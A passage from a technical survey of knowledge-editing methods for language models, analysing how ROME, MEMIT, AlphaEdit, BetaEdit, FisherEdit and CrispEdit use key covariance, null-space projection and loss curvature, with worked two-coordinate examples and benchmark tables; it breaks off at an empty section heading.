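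Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, tested how much text the editors need. Editing scores were worse at the minimum. With twice the minimum, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL scored nearly the same as with 44 million tokens, while Llama-2-7B needed ten times the minimum to do so reliably. For small batches of edits, MEMIT's matrix for Llama-2 sometimes had no inverse even above the minimum, probably because the keys were highly correlated. Adding a small regularisation term fixed this. The scores cover the new facts and their neighbours. The researchers didn't test whether using less reference text does more damage to other abilities, where errors in the rare directions might show up.

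More text of the same kind can't enlarge an eigenvalue whose true value is small. Even with unlimited text, the second eigenvalue in the example would still be 0.01 and the rare key would still receive 9.9R. Regularisation adds μ to every eigenvalue by replacing C with C + μI. The table shows the results of making this replacement in ROME's formula, with the disturbance measured using the original C.

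| Matrix used in place of C | Common key (1, 0) receives | Rare key (0, 1) receives | Average squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.01R | 9.9R | 0.99‖R‖² |
| C + 0.1I | 0.10R | 9.0R | 1.8‖R‖² |
| C + I | 0.50R | 5.0R | 25‖R‖² |
| I | 0.99R | 0.10R | 98‖R‖² |

Here μ = 0.1 is ten times the small eigenvalue but reduces the effect on the rare key by only 9%. Halving that effect requires μ = 1, which makes the average disturbance about 25 times as large.

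### Single edits that break a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied ROME to the CounterFact statements one at a time, starting from the original model each time. They measured each edited model's perplexity, the exponential of its average cross-entropy loss, on 50 ordinary sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. A single edit collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21, which is fewer than one statement in 250 for each model. Across the three models, these cases involved 107 different statements. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero.

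In one case, GPT-2 XL collapsed after an edit that changed the maker of Apple's Motion software to Microsoft. Its perplexity was 6,275, but its locality score was perfect.

Nearly all the statements that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J begin with a subject that is a single common word, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". The subjects of the statements that broke Llama-2 usually end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr."

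The cause was a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found it independently. The code uses the averaged key k\* in some places and the key k° of the original prompt, without a random prefix, in others, so its denominator is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k° instead of k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

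The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, and small eigenvalues of C can only make it larger, but two different keys can bring it close to zero. In the two-coordinate example, if k° is (1, −0.0009) and k\* is still (1, 0.1), the denominator becomes 0.01 − 0.009 = 0.001, so for the same R the update is about a thousand times too large. With the identity in place of C, the denominator would be about 1. So C⁻¹ can make the mismatch far more dangerous, because it gives so much weight to small differences in a rare coordinate. But neither research team ran the faulty code with the identity, so how much C⁻¹ contributed to the real collapses is unknown.

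The denominators that Yang and colleagues measured fit this account. In GPT-2 XL, they averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2. The numerators differed much less. For the edits that caused collapse, they were at most about twice as large as for ordinary edits in the two GPT models, and smaller in Llama-2.

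One-word subjects are dangerous because, without a prefix, they are the first token of the input. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. First tokens therefore have almost the same key whatever the word is, and adding a prefix moves the subject's key far from that shared key. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 did not collapse after these edits because their tokenisers put a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, all three collapsed too.

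Both teams prevented the collapses by using one kind of key throughout. With the averaged key everywhere, the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's former collapse cases was 70.7, compared with 26,085 under the old code and 68.8 for the unedited model. After Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, 97.9% of the new answers were more probable than the old ones, compared with 62.4% under the old code.

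The repair left some problems unsolved. On the former collapse cases, efficacy was only 5.2% for GPT-2 XL and 30.6% for GPT-J, because the edit stores the fact under the averaged key, while the test prompt produces the unprefixed one. Putting random text before the test prompt raised efficacy to 100% in both models, but the edits still generalised to only 16.9% and 32.9% of paraphrases. Yang and colleagues didn't find out why a final full stop causes trouble in Llama-2. Over long runs, the corrected ROME still made increasingly large updates, and general ability still declined.

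### The covariance trap

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) attributes a different failure to C⁻¹, in which an edited model recalls a new fact in one wording but not in another. Liu and colleagues study several edits to the same subject. MEMIT computes a key from the subject and the words before it, so new facts about Apple's chief executive and Apple's headquarters can share a key. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) avoids conflicting values for that key by searching for one value that produces all of the subject's new facts. When Liu and colleagues tested this method on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, efficacy was 99.2% with the original declarative prompts and 75.5% with questions inside a chat instruction.

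Liu and colleagues explain the gap with two distances in the space of values. The tolerance is the largest random displacement of the stored value that leaves the answer intact. The deviation is ‖ΔWδ‖, where δ is the difference between the key of the question and the key used for the edit. Recall should fail when the deviation exceeds the tolerance. They argue that C⁻¹ inflates the deviation because C is highly anisotropic, meaning its eigenvalues differ enormously between directions. C⁻¹ therefore multiplies any part of δ along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue by a huge number. They measured both distances on 200 samples.

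| Average distance | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one new fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several new facts per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation with C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation with the identity | 17.4 | 2.2 |

Liu and colleagues' editor, RoSE, drops the covariance C and uses ΔW = RKᵀ(I + KKᵀ)⁻¹. They consider C unnecessary for protecting other facts because the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen and about 0.11 in Llama. To increase the tolerance, RoSE also averages gradients over eight phrasings of each fact while searching for the value.

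RoSE did better in nearly all of the tests. On the chat questions, efficacy rose from 75.5% to 86.7% for Qwen and from 75.1% to 87.3% for Llama, while locality fell by half a point or less. On 893 questions about seven long conversations, a word-overlap score rose from 15.9 to 21.9 for Qwen and from 14.4 to 24.5 for Llama. Putting C back or removing the averaging over phrasings lowered efficacy, but RoSE with either change alone still beat MEMIT-Merge.

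Replacing C helps in this setting, but the evidence doesn't show that C⁻¹ itself causes the failure. One reason is that the mathematical argument doesn't work. The deviation is the length of RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹δ. Liu and colleagues leave out the factor RKᵀ and assume that KᵀC⁻¹δ is about zero, which reduces the rest to C⁻¹δ. However, the full expression equals R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹δ, so under their assumption the deviation would be about zero, but they measured 26.1.

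Whether C⁻¹ increases the deviation depends on the direction of δ. In the two-coordinate example with ROME's formula, a question with the key (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.1) receives 0.01R with C and 0.99R with the identity, so C loses the new fact, as the covariance trap predicts. But a question with the key (0.5, 0.1) receives 0.995R with C and only 0.5R with the identity, so C makes the edit more robust in this case. Rewording a prompt could move the key in either direction. In the measurements, C increased the average deviation by a factor of 1.5 in Qwen and 1.2 in Llama, which is modest given the enormous eigenvalues on which the theory is based.

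Replacing C with the identity also changes the edit's strength. MEMIT normally multiplies C by λ, while RoSE gives the identity a weight of 1. For a single key, the share of R that the edit writes at k\* is b/(1 + b), where b is k\*ᵀ(λC)⁻¹k\* with the covariance and ‖k\*‖² with the identity. Writing less at k\* can by itself make the identity version's deviation smaller, and writing more could by itself explain the better recall. Liu and colleagues could have separated strength from direction by scaling the identity until both versions wrote the same amount at k\*, but they used it unscaled.

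The drop in tolerance seems at least as important as the deviation. MEMIT also uses C⁻¹ for single facts, but its tolerance there is four to six times as large. Liu and colleagues use that larger tolerance to explain why such edits survive a change of wording. In Llama, even with the identity alone, the deviation was 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7. The tolerance is only a rough guide, because it describes random displacements, and a change of wording doesn't displace the value at random.

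The case for omitting C entirely is even weaker. If the identity matrix is used instead, about 4% of an edit carries over to an unrelated key of the same length when the two keys have a cosine of 0.04. This effect is negligible in the batches of four to ten facts that Liu and colleagues describe, but it could add up over thousands. Keys for similar subjects overlap more. Those for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5, and an edit to one phone changed the answer about the other, with or without C.

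Liu and colleagues tested edited models on unrelated facts but not on arithmetic or code. Kwon and colleagues still cite the covariance trap to explain why edited models lose those abilities. Their own remedy preserves far more arithmetic ability, even though it keeps C⁻¹ and changes only the text used to measure C. Inverting C therefore can't be the whole explanation for the loss of arithmetic.

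## Editors that project changes into an approximate null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed AlphaEdit to end MEMIT's compromise between fitting new facts and preserving old outputs. The method confines its edits to the approximate null space of C instead of inverting C.

### How AlphaEdit computes an edit

The editor collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, stores them as the columns of a matrix K₀, and finds the eigenvectors of their covariance. It discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above a threshold τ and makes the rest the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes its components along the discarded eigenvectors and changes nothing else.

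Fang and colleagues set τ to 0.01, while *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) gives it as 0.02. The published formula uses the sum K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same eigenvectors as the average C but eigenvalues 100,000 times as large. If the threshold applied to the sum, a direction would pass only when the keys' mean squared component along it was below 0.0000002. Nearly all directions passed in later measurements, so the threshold presumably applies to the average.

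The edit must satisfy ΔW = ΔWP, so that it acts only on the part of a key that P keeps. Let K hold the new keys, R their residuals and K_p the keys of all earlier edits. AlphaEdit minimises

‖ΔWK − R‖² + ‖ΔWK_p‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW and λ is 1 in the published version. The first term installs the new facts, the second protects earlier edits and the third keeps the edit short. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔW(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + λI) = RKᵀP, and therefore

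ΔW = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + λI)⁻¹.

The objective has no term that protects ordinary text, because P is supposed to do that. If the kept eigenvalues are all exactly zero, then PK₀ = 0 and (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's output for every reference key stays the same, however large the edit is and however many follow. Only the penalty protects earlier edits.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy and 67.9% locality, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. Locality was 89.5% before editing. The preprint, *AlphaEdit* (2024), also reports that scores on six language-understanding tasks stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits.

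### Why the guarantee doesn't apply

Keys in Llama-3-8B have only 14,336 coordinates, so a matrix of 100,000 keys almost certainly leaves no exact null space. Liu, Liu and Li note that C typically has full rank. Without an exact null space, the only edit with ΔWK₀ = 0 is ΔW = 0, so AlphaEdit can change the weights only by treating small eigenvalues as zero.

The cost of the rounding follows from the eigenvectors. An edit confined to the kept subspace disturbs the reference outputs by a mean square of

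tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σ λᵢ‖ΔWuᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over the kept eigenvectors uᵢ, and λᵢ is the eigenvalue of uᵢ. Every λᵢ is at most τ, so the total is at most τ‖ΔW‖². The root-mean-square disturbance can therefore reach √τ‖ΔW‖, which is 0.14‖ΔW‖ for τ = 0.02. Because this is an average, a rare key can fare much worse: one key in 10,000 could have a component of 14 along such a direction if the others had none.

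Suppose an editor makes 2,000 edits, each of length 1. If the edits are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √2,000, or about 45, and the bound on the disturbance is 6.3. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 2,000 and the bound is 283.

The two-coordinate example from the previous section, with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 and the new key k\* = (1, 0.1), shows what projection changes. For a first edit of one fact, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

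ΔW = R(Pk\*)ᵀ / (λ + ‖Pk\*‖²).

With τ = 0.02, P keeps only the second coordinate, so Pk\* = (0, 0.1). The common key (1, 0) receives no change, compared with 0.01R under ROME. With λ = 1, however, the target key receives only 0.01/1.01 of R, about 1%, so the edit fails. Lowering λ almost to zero makes the edit succeed, but the rare key (0, 1) then receives 10R, slightly more than under ROME.

The average squared disturbance in that case is ‖R‖², compared with 0.99‖R‖² for ROME, which minimises this quantity. Unless an exact null space exists, a single projected edit that writes the same amount can at best match ROME. Projection can still help with other things, such as numerical stability or the interaction between edits.

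### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu, Liu and Li measured the leakage directly as ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − WK₀‖, where ΔW is the sum of all edits so far. Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily, with or without the term for earlier keys, and often exceeded MEMIT's.

That term is meant to protect earlier edits, but it also had a large effect on general ability. Liu, Liu and Li call an editor history-aware if it has such a term. After 2,000 edits with history-aware editing, Llama-3's efficacy was 95.6% and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 59.8. Without the term, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10.

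They explain this with a theorem about MEMIT-style updates made one fact at a time. If two edits have overlapping keys, a history-aware editor must keep the first key's output unchanged, so it writes the second fact mainly along the part of the second key that the first doesn't share. The edits then point less in the same direction, and their sum is shorter. By the theorem, the history-aware sum always has the smaller norm, provided that no two updates conflict, meaning the inner product of every pair is zero or positive.

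The inequality isn't always strict, because both methods compute identical updates when the keys are orthogonal and the penalty on old outputs is equal in all directions. A shorter sum lowers the upper limit on leakage but not necessarily the leakage itself, which also depends on the sum's direction. The assumption about conflict is demanding because it must hold for every pair of edits in a sequence of thousands.

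Liu, Liu and Li consider the assumption reasonable for CounterFact, where each edit has its own subject. They also tested a case where it is less plausible, by taking the key from the last token of the prompt. That token is often a word like "is", so many edits share nearly the same key. With these keys, efficacy on Llama-3 was 54.7% after 300 history-aware edits and zero after 2,000. Several edits to one subject would cause a similar problem.

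Another experiment tested three ways to shorten MEMIT's updates without using the history: doubling its penalty on old outputs, replacing the earlier keys with keys from random subjects, and deleting the small entries of each update. All three reduced the total length somewhat but made the edits less successful. Limiting the length seems to work best when the editor keeps a record of the directions it has already used.

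BetaEdit, the paper's own editor, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores MEMIT's penalty on ΔWK₀ inside the kept subspace, so it penalizes a change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01 more than an equal change along one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. It also recomputes P every 1,000 edits from the reference keys and all the keys edited so far. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact after edits made one at a time, using history-aware versions of all three editors.

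| Editor | Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edits | Llama-3-8B, 10,000 | Qwen3-4B, 5,000 | Qwen3-4B, 10,000 | GPT-J, 5,000 | GPT-J, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 0% | 85.3% | 0% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama-3 still scored 57.4 on MMLU, but its locality fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. Locality was low even before editing because the test counts an answer only if it is the model's first choice.

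BetaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3 was zero at 5,000 edits if it lacked either the restored penalty or the recomputed projector. The failure without the recomputed projector is puzzling, because history-aware MEMIT has similar penalties and no projector, yet it kept 87.1%. The penalty weights may differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is no evidence that AlphaEdit's fixed projector was helping. MEMIT also remained effective after 10,000 edits when Liu, Liu and Li added the recomputed projector to it.

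*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projector after every batch by removing the directions of the newly edited keys. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, EvoEdit's efficacy was 98.3%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. In a separate run of 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the first 100 facts fell by 2% under EvoEdit and by 53% under AlphaEdit.

EvoEdit's theory is less convincing than these results. It starts from an exact projector that requires inverting K₀ᵀK₀, which is impossible when K₀ has more columns than rows. With a full-rank C, the exact projector is zero, so any projector that permits an edit differs from it by 1 in the norm the paper uses. The paper's error bound is capped at 1, so it guarantees nothing about ordinary text. EvoEdit does protect earlier edits well.

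### What the projector removes

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen eigenvalues of Llama-3-8B's key covariance exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold. The projector P was therefore almost the identity matrix. The projectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B were similar.

If P is exactly the identity, AlphaEdit's formula becomes

ΔW = RKᵀ(K_pK_pᵀ + KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

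For a first batch with λ = 1, this is the formula of RoSE, the covariance-trap study's editor, which leaves out C on purpose. So an editor whose whole rationale is the null space of C comes very close to one that ignores C.

Yang, Fu and colleagues then disabled the projector and changed nothing else. For most values of λ, the curves for efficacy, generalisation and locality nearly matched those with the projector on. Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. At 10⁻⁴, the size of the updates spiked sharply but temporarily, and at 10⁻³ and above it stayed bounded.

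Above that point, though, λ has little effect. For λ between 10⁻³ and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points for Llama, 1.6 for Qwen and 0.4 for Olmo. An editor needs enough regularisation to keep the updates from growing too large, but tuning its strength beyond that gains little.

Other figures in the study suggest that P has some effect. In one ablation, which penalised every weight equally with λ = 10⁻³ and used no projector, Llama's locality was 72.2%. AlphaEdit, with its projector and the same λ, scored 75.0%, with almost identical efficacy and generalisation. These are single runs, and the 2.7-point difference may not replicate, but it is nearly as large as the gain the study attributes to its own method. The comparison with and without P also covered only the three editing scores, so it doesn't rule out an effect on arithmetic or code, which locality predicts poorly.

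In the *AlphaEdit* preprint, however, adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editors, PRUNE and RECT, improved editing scores by 28% and general ability by 43% on average. The projection might help editors that lack AlphaEdit's penalty on the length of the update but be redundant in those that have it. Another possible cause is that the baseline MEMIT may have been run without the term for earlier keys. Fang and colleagues include that term in their formula for MEMIT, but their MEMIT broke down within 2,000 edits, as the version without the term does in the BetaEdit tests.

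When Yang, Fu and colleagues lowered the default threshold so that P removed more directions, locality improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. They conclude that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs. In the two-coordinate example, P removes the larger part of k\*, and the target then receives 1% of R at λ = 1. Lowering λ would restore the edit there but make the update longer. They describe changing only the threshold, so some of the lost efficacy may come from a λ that had become too large for the shortened keys.

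FisherEdit replaces the projector with a penalty on changes to each weight, proportional to the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is estimated from 1,000 MMLU questions. The penalty discourages changes where curvature is high but doesn't rule out any direction. On about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, FisherEdit scored 75.7% for locality, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit. Over three runs with shuffled edits, the locality gap shrank to 0.2 points, while FisherEdit led by 2.5 points in generalisation. Scores on code, science questions and instruction following stayed stable with FisherEdit, but with AlphaEdit they fell noticeably on code and graduate-level science.

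### An independent reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", reran the released code and tested four claims.

The first claim was that editing leaves behaviour on preserved knowledge unaffected. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced the published efficacy, generalisation and locality scores, and they regard the main conclusions as supported within the original setting. But taken literally, the claim fails even there, since the published scores never showed perfect preservation. After 2,000 edits, locality on CounterFact had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 83.4% to 75.7% for GPT-J.

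The second claim, that the guarantee carries over to other architectures without modification, held for only some models. Efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B and 97.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, but 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already gave nearly random probabilities in this test.

Suresh and Hariharan attribute the poor results on Gemma-2 to a normalisation step after the feed-forward block, which rescales whatever the edit writes. This could well explain why new facts don't take hold, but not why locality fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. If the edited layer's output for a key were unchanged, the normalised output would be unchanged too.

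To test the third claim, that protection continues far beyond 3,000 edits, they extended the runs to 10,000 edits. They concluded that the protection is real but limited.

| CounterFact efficacy | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

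These scores only compare the new answer with the old one, so a model that no longer distinguishes between them scores about 50%. At 5,000 edits, generalisation and locality were also close to 50% for all four models. That looks like complete failure on these prompts, which "degradation" understates.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, because a model that had lost its edits at 5,000 would have to regain them while receiving 5,000 more. A fault in the measurement at 5,000 edits seems more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open. GPT-J's scores on other tasks declined only gradually, and Liu, Liu and Li found 95.9% efficacy at 5,000 edits under a stricter criterion.

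They suggest that the shared drop near 5,000 edits might mean the null space is full. But 5,000 keys could occupy most of GPT-2 XL's 6,400 key dimensions and less than a third of GPT-J's 16,384, so simple counting doesn't support this explanation. Llama-3-8B's general abilities did decline in the same period. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

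Suresh and Hariharan couldn't confirm the fourth claim, that edited models still write coherent and correct text. Their edited models wrote incoherently, but the released code for generating text had a fault that also affected unedited models. Replacing that code improved the unedited models' output, but the edited models still wrote incoherently, so the cause could be either the editing or a second fault.

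### AlphaEdit as evidence about flat directions

On Llama-3, AlphaEdit's penalties on the edit's length and on earlier keys seem to protect the model more than confining edits to flat directions does. The projector excludes only a few dozen of 14,336 directions, and disabling it makes little difference to the editing scores. AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3 therefore give little support to the idea that flat directions are safe.

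If nearly every direction is flat by this standard, flatness can't separate harmless edits from damaging ones, because both lie mostly in flat directions. Edits without the projector did little visible harm over 1,000 edits. MEMIT's C⁻¹ pushes its updates towards small eigenvalues more strongly than AlphaEdit does, yet without a term for earlier keys, MEMIT ruins Llama-3 within 2,000 edits.

The BetaEdit ablation is more informative because it distinguishes between directions that AlphaEdit treats alike. Penalizing changes according to the small eigenvalues inside the kept subspace raised efficacy on Llama-3 after 5,000 edits from zero to 89.0%. This suggests that the mistake is treating an eigenvalue of 0.02 as zero, and that small differences in curvature matter after thousands of edits.

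GPT-J is an exception, since AlphaEdit outlasted MEMIT there by a wide margin and the extra penalty added less than a point at 5,000 edits. Yang, Fu and colleagues didn't examine the projector for GPT-J. The number of directions above a fixed threshold depends on the scale of a model's keys, so P may remove far more of them in GPT-J than in Llama-3. Projection may therefore have contributed more to AlphaEdit's success on GPT-J.

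None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the matter. That experiment would install the same facts with updates of equal length and strength, vary only the eigenvalues of the directions used, and measure performance on arithmetic and code as well as on neighbouring facts.

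## Editors that follow low curvature of the loss

CrispEdit, the editor by Ikram and colleagues, measures a weight change by its effect on the model's predictions, while AlphaEdit uses only the keys. The tests of CrispEdit are the best evidence so far that an editor can make useful changes along flat directions.

### From a constraint to a projection

CrispEdit starts from the problem of minimising the edit loss while keeping behaviour on the capability data within a distance ε of the original. Adding a capability penalty to the edit loss instead would mean processing capability data at every training step, and there is usually far more capability data than edit data.

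If the distance is the change in capability loss, the gradient term disappears only at a minimum. Ikram and colleagues therefore use a Bregman divergence. For an output that moves from f₀ to f, it is

D = ℓ(f) − ℓ(f₀) − ∇ℓ(f₀)·(f − f₀),

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The last term subtracts the change that the slope at f₀ predicts. Take the squared loss ½(f − 1)² and an output that moves from 0.4 to 0.5. The loss falls by 0.055, the slope predicts a fall of 0.06, and D is 0.005. So D counts the move as a cost even though the prediction improved. With cross-entropy loss, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new token probabilities.

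The gradient of D is zero at the original weights, because the slopes at f and f₀ are the same there. The Hessian of D therefore equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G at those weights, since every term in the remainder between them is multiplied by a derivative of D that is zero. The constraint becomes ½δᵀGδ ≤ ε, even if the model has not converged.

K-FAC then replaces G with the factors A and S for each edited layer, so that each weight direction pairs an eigenvector of A with one of S. CrispEdit bars the sharpest pairs, which together hold a fraction γ of the total curvature. It records the choice in a mask M, with 0 for each barred pair and 1 for the others. If Q is the gradient of the edit loss for the layer, the projected gradient is

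U_out((U_outᵀ Q U_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ,

where U_in and U_out hold the eigenvectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In other words, the editor rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors' coordinates, deletes the barred entries and rotates it back. For one edited matrix in Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 × 14,336 weights, M has 59 million entries. An explicit projector would have more than 3 × 10¹⁵.

CrispEdit computes the factors and the mask once, from Wikipedia text, and then fine-tunes five layers, projecting every gradient this way. Once the curvature is stored, 3,000 edits take about six minutes on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

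### The proof about AlphaEdit

For edits to the same single layer, AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the null space of G. The layer affects the output for example i only through Wkᵢ, where kᵢ is the key. By the chain rule, the first-order change in the output is Jᵢ(ΔWkᵢ), where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to Wkᵢ. If ΔW is in AlphaEdit's exact null space, ΔWkᵢ = 0 for every example, so all these changes are zero. G is built entirely from these changes, so ΔW is also in the null space of G.

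Ikram and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is needlessly restrictive. But both editors work with approximate null spaces, and neither space has to contain the other. Suppose a layer has input eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and output eigenvalues 10 and 0.01.

| Input eigenvalue | Output eigenvalue | Curvature | CrispEdit, γ = 0.9 | CrispEdit, γ = 0.995 | AlphaEdit, τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | barred | barred | barred |
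| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | allowed | barred | allowed |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | allowed | allowed | barred |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

At γ = 0.995, each editor allows a direction that the other blocks. CrispEdit will change the output for a common key if the change barely affects the later layers, and it protects the output for a rare key if a change would affect them strongly.

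On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's default projector removes only a few dozen input directions, so it barely restricts edits in practice. Ikram and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they attribute AlphaEdit's damage to a threshold so loose that the null space is a poor approximation. The better argument for CrispEdit is that it chooses directions more accurately, rather than that it has more of them.

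### A test of five matrices on a small network

To compare curvature matrices directly, Ikram and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST). They then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) while trying to preserve its accuracy on digits. Each run projected the gradients with one of five matrices: the exact Hessian, G, K-FAC, a corrected version of K-FAC, or the covariance of the layer inputs. The threshold γ ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9999999.

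The Hessian gave the best trade-off between the two accuracies, with G close behind. Both versions of K-FAC followed G reasonably well, and the input covariance did clearly worse. This supports including the output side of the curvature, which key-based editors leave out.

In the small test on digits, the researchers recomputed the projector whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For the language models, they measured the curvature only once, at the original weights. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026), which uses K-FAC to remove knowledge from language models, rebuilds its local approximation after each update because the curvature changes with the weights. The small test was also easier because the curvature was measured on digits, the same task the network had to preserve. For the language models, it was measured on Wikipedia text, which also has to stand in for arithmetic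 and instruction following.

### Three thousand edits to Llama-3-8B

The main experiment applied 3,000 edits from each of three datasets to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model wrote its own answers, and another language model graded them. Some prompts contained only the question, and others introduced it with "Please answer the question", which Ikram and colleagues call question-answering (QA) context. The table shows results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

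| Editor | Reliability, QA context | Reliability, question only | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 40.5 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 55.0 |
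| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 52.0 |

CrispEdit-Seq, the sequential version, adds the loss curvature for the new facts to a running average after every 100 edits, so that later edits avoid disturbing those facts.

CrispEdit caused no visible loss of arithmetic ability, while AlphaEdit lowered the GSM8K score by 28 points and MEMIT reduced it to zero. CrispEdit's rise from 73.5 to 76.0 is five more correct answers out of 200 and could easily be chance.

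Adam-NSCL also projects its gradients, but it uses only the input covariance to do so. It did much more damage than CrispEdit, as one would expect from the LeNet-5 result, although the two methods' training settings may also differ. Under the older scoring method, which supplies the correct preceding tokens, Adam-NSCL scored 98.8% and CrispEdit 99.1%. When generating text freely, the Adam-NSCL model answered a question about a bird's conservation status by repeating "endangered species" many times, and the grader is instructed to count repeated answers as wrong.

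LocBF-FT's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. It fine-tunes one carefully chosen layer without using curvature, yet it preserved the benchmark scores about as well as CrispEdit did. The projection therefore helps by letting CrispEdit change five layers, and so store more facts, without doing worse on these benchmarks.

The reliability of CrispEdit's edits depends heavily on the form of the question. On CounterFact, it fell from 79.4% with QA context to 38.4% without it, and on WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from Wikidata, it fell from 77.0% to 28.4%. AlphaEdit was more reliable than CrispEdit without QA context, at 50.5% on CounterFact and 73.9% on WikiBigEdit, but it made the model much worse at arithmetic.

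CrispEdit also disturbed neighbouring facts. Its locality score on CounterFact was 55.2%, compared with 89.4% for the unedited model and 69.1% for AlphaEdit. Although CrispEdit best preserved general ability, it was worse than AlphaEdit at leaving similar facts unchanged. This may be because a few thousand neighbouring facts contribute little to curvature measured on general text.

Ikram and colleagues summarise the damage as less than 1% on average. That is right for Llama-3, where gains on other benchmarks offset a fall of three to four points on ARC-Challenge. It is wrong for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose average over the five benchmarks fell by 3.9 to 6.7 points, depending on the dataset. After the ZsRE edits, its IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8.

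### Threshold, reference text and 10,000 edits

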